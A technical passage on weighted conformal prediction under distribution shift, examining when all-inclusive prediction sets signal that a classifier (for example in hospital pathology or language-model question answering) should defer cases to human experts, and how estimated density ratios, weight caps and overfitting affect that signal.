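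The signal can catch such inputs if they recur and the deployment distribution includes them. For example, a faulty instrument might produce values scattered around −5 with a variance of 1. If these make up a fraction ε of deployment inputs, the density ratio at −5 is about 268,000 × ε. Once the fault affects more than roughly one input in 2,400, this ratio passes 111 and a measurement of −5 gets an all-inclusive set. When the fault is rarer, the same measurement gets a finite set.

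With many input variables, the signal can also flag an input that looks ordinary. Suppose the classifier uses 16 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution in calibration and a mean half a standard deviation higher in deployment. Together these small changes amount to a shift of two standard deviations in one direction, so the rule again defers about 9% of patients. One deferred patient might have all 16 measurements 0.85 standard deviations above the calibration average. No single measurement is unusual, and the patient is closer to the average overall than about three-quarters of calibration patients, so a detector based on distance from the average would not flag them. The density ratio is high because calibration patients are rarely above average on all 16 measurements at once.

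A hospital that worries about one-off inputs therefore needs a separate check of how rare an input is in the calibration data, such as an unweighted conformal outlier test whose score is high on both sides.

### Lack of support and ambiguity

Suppose a classifier chooses among three diagnoses, and its finite threshold admits any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A slide with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 gets a prediction set containing all three. The calibration set may contain hundreds of similar slides, and the test-point share may be only 0.1%. In that case, there is plenty of calibration evidence about the error rate on such slides, but the classifier can't tell the diagnoses apart.

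The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes two terms that fit this distinction, vacuity (an absence of evidence for a prediction) and dissonance (a conflict in the evidence). An infinite threshold is a form of vacuity, which a hospital can reduce by labelling more patients of the same type. More labels would do little to resolve the ambiguous slide, but a different stain or a second biopsy might help.

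A system should therefore log the test point's share of the total weight as well as the size of the set. If the set is full but the share is below α, the model's scores failed to rule out any answer. Full sets are common when there are only two possible answers, and a log of set sizes alone wouldn't separate these cases from inputs outside the calibration data.

A full set with a finite threshold still reflects the model's uncertainty, and experts may not be uncertain about the same input. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with several experts' diagnoses of each input, using three conformal methods and three neural networks. The sets reliably contained the correct class but often also included unlikely ones.

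In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) measured how set size changes on unfamiliar inputs. They calibrated a classifier on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, without weights, and then corrupted other photographs with effects such as blur, snow and frost. They called a photograph easy if the model gave its correct label a high probability, and hard otherwise. For easy photographs, the median set contained one label without corruption and one or two with it. For hard photographs, it contained 15 labels without corruption and between 41 and 63 with it.

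Set size depended more on how difficult a photograph was than on how unfamiliar it was. An easy corrupted photograph usually got a much smaller set than a hard ordinary one. These small sets were appropriate because the model still did well on those photographs, but set size would be a poor way to find unfamiliar inputs.

### Dedicated out-of-distribution detectors

Many out-of-distribution (novelty) detectors use the energy score, which combines a neural network's raw outputs for all classes into a single number. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses ideas from conformal prediction to create artificial outliers for training, but it detects real outliers with an energy score rather than the size of a prediction set.

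In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) use conformal prediction to correct out-of-distribution detectors' performance figures, which can be too optimistic when the test set is small. They also use the detectors' scores as nonconformity scores and report better results than with existing conformal methods. In weighted conformal prediction, such a score could change the finite sets but not which thresholds are infinite.

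Neither paper compares how well all-inclusive weighted sets and a detector find unfamiliar inputs, so it is unclear how many each would catch. The normal example suggests that the answer would depend on the test. Mixing many outliers into the deployment data would favour the density ratio more than presenting them one at a time would.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares other deferral rules on shifted data. The models screened a collection of 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye for glaucoma, which about 3% of them showed. Two models learned during training when to defer, while five others deferred when an estimate of their uncertainty passed a cut-off. Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, on the images each model did not defer.

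Adding blur or noise to the test images made the models that had learned to defer erratic. One of them kept deferring images that it would have classified correctly. The most reliable method, SWAG, estimates uncertainty by sampling different versions of the network's weights. Its balanced accuracy kept rising as it deferred more images. However, with some of the uncertainty methods, a small change to the cut-off could send every image to a human.

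None of the models acceptably classified photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not compare how the models deferred on them. A hospital in that position should defer on every image. A correct density ratio would lead to that decision, however confident the model was, if the new camera's images had no counterpart in the calibration data.

### Changes in the answers

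The test-point share depends only on inputs, so a change in the answers can't affect it. Suppose the hospital adopts new diagnostic criteria while its patients stay the same. Every density ratio is 1 and every threshold is finite, but some of the old labels are now wrong. The prediction sets could miss the new diagnosis for every patient whose diagnosis changed without triggering any deferrals.

Ai and Ren (2025), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, treat the two kinds of change separately. Unlabelled deployment inputs reveal a change in the inputs, so they correct for it with density ratios. Without labels from deployment, nothing reveals a change in the answers, so they guard against the worst change that the user considers possible. The method works as follows:

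1. Weight the calibration scores by the density ratio, with the usual placeholder at infinity.
2. Choose ρ, the largest change to allow in the distribution of answers given an input. One way to measure the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.
3. Find the level β at which coverage would still be 1 − α after the worst change of that size.
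4. Use the β quantile of the weighted scores as the threshold.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, β is the solution above 1 − α of

(1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β] + α ln[α/(1 − β)] = ρ.

At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, β is about 0.937. The threshold then becomes infinite when the test-point share exceeds 6.3% rather than 10%, and a finite set needs the equivalent of 15 calibration examples rather than nine. In the example with means 0 and 2, deferrals rise from about 9% to 13.5% of deployment inputs.

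The added deferrals still go to patients with high density ratios and do not identify the patients whose diagnoses changed. A higher threshold protects patients with lower density ratios by making their prediction sets larger.

Ai and Ren tested the method on simulated data with 50 input variables and a 90% coverage target. In the deployment data, they raised the probability of errors of more than 1.86 standard deviations by a factor of 1.59, which corresponds to ρ = 0.01. This change reduces the coverage of 90% intervals to about 86%, even if the model is perfect. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction fell short of the target, while their method came very close to it when they set ρ to its true value.

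In tests, an earlier method that guards against the worst joint change in inputs and answers often returned infinite intervals, because it allowed for changes in the inputs that had not happened. Such an interval reflects the size of the assumed worst case much more than the particular input, so it would be a poor reason to single out a patient.

The results were similar on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Ai and Ren calibrated on New York, tested on South Dakota and aimed for 80% coverage. Weighting helped but did not reach the target. Their method came close to 80% for a wide range of ρ.

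Choosing ρ is the hard part. Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a small labelled sample from deployment, or comparing the sets for several values if no such sample is available. A hospital that defers some patients collects new diagnoses only for those with high density ratios. To detect changes among the other patients, it would also have to send a random sample of them to a pathologist. A sample of 100 has a 4% chance of containing 16 or more misses if coverage among these patients is 90%, and about a 99% chance if coverage has fallen to 75%.

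### Whether people do better on the deferred inputs

Deferral helps only if the person who takes over is more likely to be right than the model. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme decision-makers, an expert verifier who recognises the correct answer whenever the set contains it and a random guesser who picks any answer from the set. Given an all-inclusive set of ten diagnoses, the verifier is always right and the guesser is right 10% of the time. The set rules nothing out, so the outcome depends entirely on the person. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that a prediction set, unlike a list of probabilities, doesn't show which of its members are more credible.

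No experiment appears to have used an infinite threshold from weighted conformal prediction to decide which cases people receive. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes two related lines of research, on prediction sets as advice to experts and on systems that learn which cases to leave to experts. The closest evidence comes from three sets of experiments with paid online participants.

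Zhang and colleagues ran the most relevant one, because it included unfamiliar inputs. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, 12 of them corrupted, from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal prediction set with a 95% coverage target. For hard corrupted photographs, the estimated accuracy was:

| Average size of the prediction set | No prediction | Top label | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
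|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

A set of 30 labels nearly doubled people's accuracy, but a set of 91 labels was no better than no prediction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be best in the second case. An all-inclusive set would have contained all 1,000 labels, so it would presumably have been no more useful than the set of 91. People were less accurate when shown the model's top label or top ten labels than they were on their own, which supports handing over inputs with all-inclusive sets without showing those labels.

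The same figures give reason to be cautious about relying on people. Without a prediction, participants mislabelled almost half of the photographs in the group with the largest sets and three-quarters of those in the other group. The corruption had made the images harder for humans as well as for the model. A patient unlike those in the calibration data may not be harder for a human expert, since a paediatric pathologist, for example, is used to children's slides. The results also rest on only ten photographs per group.

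On easy corrupted photographs, by contrast, people who saw the model's top label were right about 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for those who saw a prediction set. The density ratio doesn't depend on difficulty, so a rule based on it would also defer on cases like these, where the model's answer is useful. A hospital that hid the model's answer on every flagged case would lose that benefit.

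*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial on familiar inputs. The three tasks were recognising objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, and types of named entity in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set with the same coverage. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three answers on all three tasks, and more accurate than with no help.

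People without help did worse on examples with larger conformal sets, so the model and the humans tended to struggle with the same cases. On the emotion task, participants with conformal sets were right 59% of the time, while the model's top answer was right 67% of the time. Deferring a case because the model is unsure can therefore lower accuracy. These tasks needed no specialist knowledge and involved no distribution shift, so the results apply more to ambiguous inputs than to inputs outside the calibration data.

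Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, considered deferring the inputs with the largest prediction sets to an expert, but objected that nothing ensures the expert will be accurate on them. Their system instead learns which inputs suit the expert, defers those, and calibrates on the rest. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, deferring 20% of inputs cut the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36. With a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time, overall accuracy rose from 65% to 72%.

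Babbar and colleagues showed 15 images to 60 people. Half saw prediction sets for every image, and the others saw smaller sets for 12 images and no prediction for the three that the system deferred. Accuracy was 67% in the first group and 76% in the second. Part of the gain came from the choice of images, because the researchers picked three deferred images whose sets omitted the correct label. People who saw those sets chose a wrong label from them 93% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues object that such hand-picking invalidates the coverage guarantee.

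Taking the sets away removed the misleading advice, but the reported averages imply that participants who saw no prediction labelled only about 28% of the deferred images correctly. An all-inclusive set can't mislead by omitting the right answer, but it gives no help to a person who doesn't recognise the image.

It therefore matters who receives the case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to assign inputs to several experts without training a separate deferral model. The test-point share alone doesn't show what is unfamiliar about a slide, so a hospital can't use it alone to choose the right specialist. The hospital could use the share to decide that a child's slide needs a human, and the child's age to choose a paediatric pathologist.

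### What heavy deferral costs

Under the coverage guarantee, a deferred patient counts as a success even if the pathologist gets the diagnosis wrong. If the system defers a fraction d of patients and pathologists misdiagnose a fraction h of those, the guarantee limits the combined error rate only to α + d × h. In the example with means 0 and 2, d is about 9%. If pathologists misdiagnosed half of those patients, the limit would rise from 10% to about 14.4%.

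Deferral could still be the better choice if the classifier would have been wrong more often on the same patients. The hospital can check this by recording the classifier's answer for each deferred patient and comparing it with the eventual diagnosis.

The more obvious drawback of deferral is the human time it takes. With 1,000 patients a week and ten minutes per case, a 9% deferral rate takes about 15 hours of a pathologist's week. The 36% rate in the earlier example, which had 500 calibration examples and a slightly larger shift, would take 60 hours. Rushed pathologists may make more mistakes, so h may rise with d.

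Deferral can also change how people treat the answers the system does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this in a preregistered experiment on personal finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on every decision, while others used a system that sometimes abstained and told them it advised selectively. Abstention made participants who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they received, but tended to make those with little confidence in their own expertise less willing.

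Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Confident users have to reconcile each recommendation with their own judgement, and abstention spares them some of that work. Less confident users have to decide without the help they were relying on. A hospital might therefore see different effects on senior pathologists and on trainees who use the classifier for advice. The experiment withheld advice at random and kept the quality of the remaining advice constant, so it measured how users react to abstention, not how much it helps to abstain on the right cases.

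## What estimated density ratios do to the signal

So far the hospital has usually known the true density ratio. In practice it has to estimate the ratio from the inputs of its calibration patients and of a sample of deployment patients who have no diagnosis yet. Estimation errors affect coverage and the choice of patients to defer differently, so an estimate that keeps coverage at 90% can still send the wrong patients to the pathologist.

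### Turning the problem into classification

The most common method trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart:

1. Label every calibration input 0 and every unlabelled deployment input 1, ignoring the diagnoses.
2. Train a classifier that outputs p̂(x), its estimate of the probability that an input x came from deployment.
3. Use the odds ŵ(x) = p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) in place of the density ratio.

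If the classifier is trained on n calibration inputs and m deployment inputs, the true odds that x is a deployment input are m/n times the density ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues leave out the factor m/n because it cancels when the procedure normalizes the weights.

Estimating each density separately, by placing a smooth bump on every input, works badly with more than a few input variables. Laghuvarapu and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid it, but they also warn that the alternative, the classifier method, needs accurate probabilities. For the deferral rule, accuracy matters most at probabilities close to 1, where it is hardest to check. With 1,000 inputs of each kind and α = 0.1, the rule defers when the odds exceed about 111, a probability of 0.991. If a classifier outputs 0.985 for a patient whose true probability is 0.995, the odds fall from 199 to 66, and the system answers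 a case it should have deferred. Among patients with a true probability of 0.991, only about one in 112 comes from the calibration set, so the hospital would need hundreds of such patients to notice the error.

Even if the classifier's odds are exact, they describe only the change in the inputs. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) gives the example of cheap air-quality sensors that respond to pollution in the same way everywhere, while pollution levels differ between places. The same reading can then imply different pollution levels in two places, so the covariate shift assumption fails. The ratio that would correct the prediction intervals depends on the unobserved pollution level and on conditions such as the weather, but not on the sensor reading. The classifier's odds recover only the average of that ratio over the pollution levels possible given the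 inputs.

### The Lei–Candès bound

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bound the coverage that an inaccurate ratio can cost. If the hospital estimates ŵ on data separate from the calibration set, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ · E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The estimated density ratio ŵ, rescaled to average 1 under the calibration distribution P, is the exact density ratio for some other deployment population, Q̂. By the original theorem, weighted conformal prediction with ŵ therefore covers at least 1 − α of patients from Q̂. The total variation distance between Q̂ and the true deployment population Q is half the mean absolute error of the rescaled ŵ under P, so a miss can be more likely under Q than under Q̂ by at most that amount.

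Suppose patients over ninety make up 1% of the calibration distribution and 20% of the deployment population, but the classifier's odds imply only 10%. The estimated ratio for these patients is 10 instead of 20, and the ratio for everyone else is slightly too high. Half the mean absolute error in the ratio is 0.1, so guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 80%. That 80% counts all-inclusive sets as successes, so if the system answers 90% of patients and defers on the rest, guaranteed coverage among those it answers is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 78%.

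In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) treat the estimated ratio as the case that occurs in practice. They prove upper and lower bounds on the error rate of a chosen threshold. These bounds depend on the error in the weights and on any change in the answers.

Coverage often falls less than the Lei–Candès bound allows. In the work on coverage for a single calibration set, Pournaderi shows that only the part of the ratio's error related to the nonconformity score can reduce coverage. If the scores have the same distribution for every kind of patient, no choice of weights reduces coverage.

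In a related result, Lei and Candès prove that coverage is approximately correct in large samples if either the density ratio or the quantiles used in the score are estimated accurately. Their model predicts a lower and an upper quantile of the answer for each input, and the score measures how far the true answer falls outside that range. If the quantiles are right, a proportion 1 − α of scores is at or below zero for every kind of input, so the threshold is close to zero under any reasonable weighting.

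An error in the estimated ratio can leave coverage intact and still change which patients are deferred to a pathologist, because the test-point share depends only on the weights. For example, if the scores are unrelated to the inputs, a hospital could assign weights at random and still reach 90% coverage, but it would also defer patients at random. Correct coverage is therefore not evidence that the system defers the right patients.

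### Why thin support makes the ratio hard to estimate

The hospital can't compute the bound, which contains the true ratio, or easily guarantee that the error is small. Wang and Goel point out that the usual statistical guarantees fail when the ratio can be extremely high, because a few inputs then contribute most of the average error.

Suppose a region of inputs holds 0.1% of the calibration distribution and 10% of the deployment population, so that the true ratio there is 100. The hospital has 500 inputs of each kind and estimates the ratio by counting. If 50 of its deployment inputs fall in the region, the estimate depends entirely on how many calibration inputs do:

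| Calibration inputs in the region | Probability | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | infinite |
| 1 | 30% | 50 |
| 2 | 8% | 25 |

No possible count gives an estimate near 100. In a region that holds 20% of one population and 30% of the other, the hospital would compare about 100 inputs with about 150, and its estimate would rarely be far off.

More sophisticated methods have the same difficulty. Least-squares importance fitting, for example, penalises a high ratio only at calibration inputs. If a region contains deployment inputs but no calibration inputs, raising the estimate there improves the fit without limit, unless the model's form prevents it. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) studies how to estimate an average over deployment inputs from labelled examples drawn elsewhere. It states that no efficient solution exists in full generality, so every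 method has to restrict either the densities or the function it averages.

The errors in the table also affect the signal directly. With the true ratio, patients in the region get all-inclusive sets at α = 0.1 unless at least five calibration examples land there, which almost never happens. With the counted ratio, a single example is enough to give all of them a finite threshold, because it also halves the estimate from its true value, making their test-point share about 9%. So in 39% of calibration samples, the system answers patients whom it should defer, based on one or two similar examples. Bhattacharyya and Barber found that weights estimated on the calibration set improve average coverage because they correct for chance differences in group size, but here the same correction hides a shortage of data.

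### The aerofoil experiment

The first test of estimated ratios in weighted conformal prediction gave encouraging results. Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA aerofoils, with five input variables such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data and calibrated on another quarter. They then created a shift by resampling from the remaining half, with probabilities that depended exponentially on two of the variables.

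At a target of 90%, coverage averaged 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true ratio. It averaged 91.0% with ratios estimated by either a logistic regression or a random forest. The logistic regression had an advantage because it assumes that the log odds are linear in the inputs, which was exactly true in this experiment. The random forest had to learn the shape of the ratio. The forest's intervals varied more in length from split to split and were sometimes much longer.

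These results show that estimated density ratios can restore average coverage with five input variables and a moderate shift. They don't show how many intervals were infinite, because Tibshirani and colleagues reported the median interval length in each split. The median stays finite unless at least half the intervals are infinite, and every infinite interval counts as covering the true value.

The random forest also gave some inputs, in about 2% of cases, a probability of exactly 1 of coming from the shifted sample, which makes the odds infinite. If a forest's probability is the proportion of its trees that vote for the shifted sample, it equals 1 whenever all of them do. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore clipped all of the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

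### How a cap removes the signal

A probability of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99, so after clipping no input can have a weight above 99. The test point's share of the total weight is therefore at most 99/(W + 99), where W is again the sum of the calibration weights. At α = 0.1, the system flags a patient only if this share exceeds 10%, which cannot happen once W reaches 891, however unfamiliar the patient is.

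For a general cap B on the weights, no input can get an infinite threshold when

W ≥ B(1 − α)/α.

The smallest sums that remove the signal are:

| Highest probability allowed | Cap on the odds | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 171 | 361 | 1,881 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 891 | 1,881 | 9,801 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 8,991 | 18,981 | 98,901 |

The cap and the sum must be on the same scale. A cap on the odds stays fixed, while the odds grow with the number of deployment inputs in the classifier's training data. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate and it is trained on the calibration set and m deployment inputs, the odds of the calibration inputs sum to about m. With probabilities clipped at 0.99 and α = 0.1, the signal therefore disappears once the hospital has collected unlabelled data from about 891 patients, whatever the size of its calibration set. More unlabelled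 data should improve the estimated ratio, but with this cap it disables the deferral rule.

The aerofoil experiment was small enough to avoid this problem. The classifier was trained on about 376 calibration inputs and 190 shifted ones, so accurate odds would have summed to about 190 over the calibration inputs. An input with odds clipped at 99 would then have had 34% of the total weight and received an infinite interval.

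A hospital with 1,000 inputs of each kind would have the same problem. If its classifier recognises children perfectly and its calibration set contains only adults, the true ratio for a child is infinite. The clipped weight gives the child 9.0% of the total weight, and the threshold is roughly the 99th percentile of the weighted adult scores. The child's set is larger than the set for an adult with a low weight, but it is still finite, so the system acts on it instead of deferring.

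A cap does much less harm if it lies above the deferral cut-off, W·α/(1 − α). It still lowers the largest calibration weights, which reduces W and may cause a few extra deferrals, but every input above the cut-off stays above it. A new input with infinite odds doesn't need a cap, because Lei and Candès give it a test-point share of 1 and return the whole real line. A cap may still be useful for calibration inputs, where an infinite weight would make W infinite and give every ordinary patient a share of zero.

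### Implementations with one threshold for every input

Some versions of weighted conformal prediction, including the one Wang and Goel use, leave out the new input's weight, so every input gets the same threshold. Pournaderi calls the resulting set the natural one to use in practice, because the user computes the threshold once and never needs a new input's weight.

Leaving out the new input's weight usually has little effect on average coverage. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the error rates with and without this weight become nearly identical in large calibration sets if the squared density ratio has a finite average. Only the version with the weight has the exact guarantee. With ten equally weighted calibration examples and a target of 90%, the commonly used threshold, which omits the weight, is the ninth smallest score and gives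 coverage of 9/11, or about 82%. Including the weight, as a placeholder score at infinity, raises the threshold to the tenth smallest score and coverage to 10/11, or about 91%.

Without the placeholder, the threshold can't be used to single out a patient for deferral, because it is the same for everyone and is finite whenever any calibration example has positive weight. In large samples the two versions agree on average, because infinite thresholds become rare as the calibration set grows. That doesn't justify dropping the placeholder for deferral, since the deferral rule exists for the inputs on which the two versions still disagree.

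Published implementations differ in whether the threshold depends on the new input's weight. Lei and Candès's algorithm includes that weight, and they provide an R package, cfcausal, for their method. The language-model method discussed below, which also has public code, returns one threshold for all inputs. A user can test any package by giving a new input an enormous weight. If the package returns a finite set, it has either capped the weight or ignored it. The hospital can still use such a package for its prediction sets and compute the test-point share separately from the uncapped weights.

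### Overfitted classifiers and smooth ones

A classifier that memorises its training data makes the system defer too often. Suppose there is no shift, so the true ratio is 1 for every patient. With 500 calibration patients, each new patient should then have a share of 0.2%. But the classifier has memorised both samples, and gives every calibration patient a probability of 0.01 and every deployment patient a probability of 0.99. The calibration weights are then about 0.01 each and sum to 5, while a deployment patient has a weight of 99. That patient's share is 95%, so the system defers every patient in the deployment sample. Clipping doesn't help, because the calibration weights are so low that it would take about 88,000 calibration patients to bring the share down to 10%.

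Training the classifier on other patients avoids most of this. The classifier may still be erratic, for example giving a probability of 0.99 to half of all patients and 0.01 to the rest, but it now makes these mistakes equally often in both groups. In that example, about 250 of the 500 calibration patients have a weight of 99 and the weights sum to nearly 25,000, so no new patient's share of the total weight is above 0.4%.

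Fitting the ratio on separate data requires more data, however, and Pournaderi observes that users almost always include the calibration inputs when they fit it. Pournaderi's analysis partly supports this practice. For models with a fixed number of parameters, such as logistic regression, reusing the calibration inputs does not harm coverage in large samples and can make it more stable. The result requires the model's flexibility to be limited, so it may not apply to a classifier that can memorise its data.

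Smooth classifiers make the opposite error on a kind of patient that neither sample contained. Suppose the calibration patients have a mean age of 50 and the deployment patients a mean age of 60, both with a standard deviation of 15 years. A logistic regression on age estimates a ratio that rises by about 4.5% with each year. The hospital then opens a children's ward. The true ratio for a five-year-old is infinite, since the calibration population included no children, but the regression extends its trend to younger ages and estimates a ratio of 0.11. With 1,000 calibration patients, the child's share is about 0.01%. The system therefore answers the case, and its signal to defer is weaker for the child than for almost any adult.

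A tree-based classifier instead gives patients younger than any in its data the same estimate as the youngest group. In both cases the estimate reflects the form of the model, since the data contain nothing about children.

A group can also be missing from the unlabelled sample by chance. If 0.5% of deployment patients have a rare condition, a sample of 500 has an 8% chance of including none of them. If 0.1% have it, the chance is 61%. Even when the sample includes two or three such patients, a smooth classifier will probably treat them as noise.

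The hospital can show this uncertainty if it can bound the ratio. Pournaderi shows how to keep a coverage guarantee when the user knows only a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The method uses the lower limit for scores at or below a candidate threshold and the upper limit for scores above it. The same idea extends to deferral. Suppose a new patient's ratio lies between 50 and 200 and the calibration weights sum to between 900 and 1,100. The patient's share of the total weight then lies between 4.3% and 18.2%. At α = 0.1, the hospital can't tell whether the set should be all-inclusive, so a cautious rule would defer.

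### Inputs with many variables

Estimation becomes harder as the number of input variables grows, and the true ratio also becomes more extreme. The earlier example with 16 measurements follows a general rule: if each of d independent normal variables shifts by δ standard deviations, the density ratio has the same distribution as it would if a single variable shifted by δ√d. A shift of 0.2 in each of 100 variables is therefore equivalent to a shift of 2 in one. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rule of thumb for the cut-off gives these deferral rates for a shift of 0.2 in every variable:

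| Input variables | Equivalent shift in one variable | Deployment inputs deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | about 0.001% |
| 100 | 2.0 | about 9% |
| 225 | 3.0 | about 47% |
| 384 | 3.9 | about 78% |

The real rates in the lower rows would probably be higher, since W is usually below n when the ratio is this extreme.

This tendency extends beyond independent normal variables. To keep every patient's ratio below 111, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P must be at most ln 111, or 4.7. The divergence adds up over independent variables, so 384 of them can average no more than 0.012 each. A normal variable reaches 0.012 if its mean shifts by just 0.16 standard deviations. A hospital that records hundreds of measurements can therefore expect a few extreme ratios unless the distribution of almost every measurement barely changes or the measurements are largely redundant.

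Many of those deferrals may be pointless. If the diagnosis and the model's score depend on only one of the 384 measurements, the hospital can weight by that measurement alone, and a shift of 0.2 then causes practically no deferrals. The full ratio flags patients who are unusual in ways unrelated to the classifier's errors.

Simulations with many variables can miss this problem. Lei and Candès tested their method with up to 100 variables and found good coverage with estimated weights. But in their simulation, the true weight of any input was at most twice that of any other, which rules out thin support. With the calibration set size they used, correct weights would never have produced an infinite interval.

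Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the number of variables in the density ratio when the user knows what caused the shift. For example, ancestry affects thousands of genetic measurements, which in turn affect life expectancy. If only the mix of ancestries changes between calibration and deployment, the ratio for all the variables together equals the ratio for ancestry alone. In another example, one hospital calibrates for a second hospital that reports only what fraction of its patients has a sensitive characteristic. That fraction is enough to compute the weights if patients with the same characteristic are alike in both hospitals. A deferral rule based on such a ratio would flag patients from groups that are rare in the calibration set, and it would be easier to check because the hospital can count the groups.

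### Weighting language-model prompts

Text varies in too many ways for anyone to estimate a density ratio on it directly. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. They then train a classifier on the embeddings to separate calibration prompts from deployment prompts and use its odds as weights.

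Lin and colleagues found that infinite thresholds are a problem even after this reduction. When the two sets of prompts differ greatly, the new prompt's weight can be so much larger than all the calibration weights that the prediction set contains every answer. They consider such sets valid but too conservative to be useful, so they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. All prompts then share one threshold, which is infinite only if the replacement weight makes up more than α of the total weight. In that case every prompt, including the ordinary ones, gets an all-inclusive set.

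They tested the weighted method on six-option multiple-choice exam questions, using 16 open-source language models and a 90% coverage target. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For several models, unweighted conformal prediction fell below 90% coverage in more than half of the pairs. The weighted method raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where unweighted coverage had been lowest. The average set size increased only modestly.

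Lin and colleagues explain in their theory why a prompt can be far from the calibration data without being risky. The coverage loss is small if prompts with nearby embeddings have similar score distributions. A model may be about as reliable on physics questions as on chemistry questions, even though a classifier easily separates the two subjects. Deferring every physics question would then waste human time. But we can't confirm from chemistry questions alone that the model is equally reliable on physics, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee weakens when scores change sharply between subjects.

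A very high weight can also come from memorisation. In 384 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any 385 prompts, even if the labels are random. If the classifier scores the prompts it trained on, the new prompts will tend to get high weights and the calibration prompts low ones, as they would if the calibration data lacked support. A designer who sees all-inclusive sets everywhere should check whether they persist when the classifier scores prompts it has not seen.

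The experiment doesn't show how useful the signal would have been. Lin and colleagues compared their method mainly with unweighted conformal prediction, so we can't tell how many questions would have received all-inclusive sets with the new prompt's own weight, or whether the models made more errors on those questions.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) avoids estimating a ratio by giving guarantees that hold for every covariate shift in a class the user specifies in advance. If the class includes a separate function for each subject, the guarantee holds for each subject and any mixture of them. The user has to name the possible shifts, which Lin and colleagues consider unrealistic for text. The guarantee also divides each function by its average over the calibration distribution. For a subject that this distribution lacks, the average is zero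 and the guarantee doesn't apply. If the prompts carry subject labels, a designer can find that gap by counting the calibration prompts in each subject, and can send prompts on the missing subjects to a human.

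## What effective sample size adds to the signal

Besides the test-point share, the hospital can use the weights to calculate an effective sample size. Kish's formula is

n_eff = (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²).

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one example holds nearly all the weight. Unlike the test-point share, it is the same for every new input.

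The two quantities are still closely related. At α = 0.1, the threshold is finite only if W/w(x), the total calibration weight divided by the new input's weight, is at least nine. Kish's formula is equivalent to n_eff = W/w̄, where w̄ is the average calibration weight when each example counts in proportion to its weight. That average estimates the mean density ratio among deployment inputs, so effective sample size is the value of W/w(x) for a deployment patient of average weight.

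### Two cases where they disagree

If the hospital serves only patients over ninety, and K calibration patients are over ninety, both counts equal K. The counts differ when deployment patients have different weights.

Suppose all 1,000 calibration weights are 1 and a new patient has a weight of 200. The effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible value. But the calibration weights add up to only five times the patient's weight, so the patient's share of the total is 200/1,200, or 16.7%. This share is larger than α = 0.1, so the set is all-inclusive.

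Now suppose one calibration example has a weight of 1,000, while the other 999 and the new patient each have a weight of 1. The calibration weights sum to 1,999 and their squares to 1,000,999, so the effective sample size is about 4. The new patient's share of the total weight is only 0.05%, so the threshold is finite, but half of the total weight lies on one example.

The threshold depends heavily on that example's score. If the score is lower than the 800th smallest of the other 999, the threshold is that 800th smallest score, and the sets cover about 80% of patients like the new one. If it is higher, it becomes the threshold, and coverage is between 80% and 100%.

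If this sample is representative, about half of all deployment patients resemble the heavily weighted example. Each of these patients has a test-point share of 33%, so the system defers on them. It answers for the other half using a threshold that depends heavily on that example, even though they don't resemble it. The test-point share doesn't reveal this dependence.

### Coverage across calibration samples

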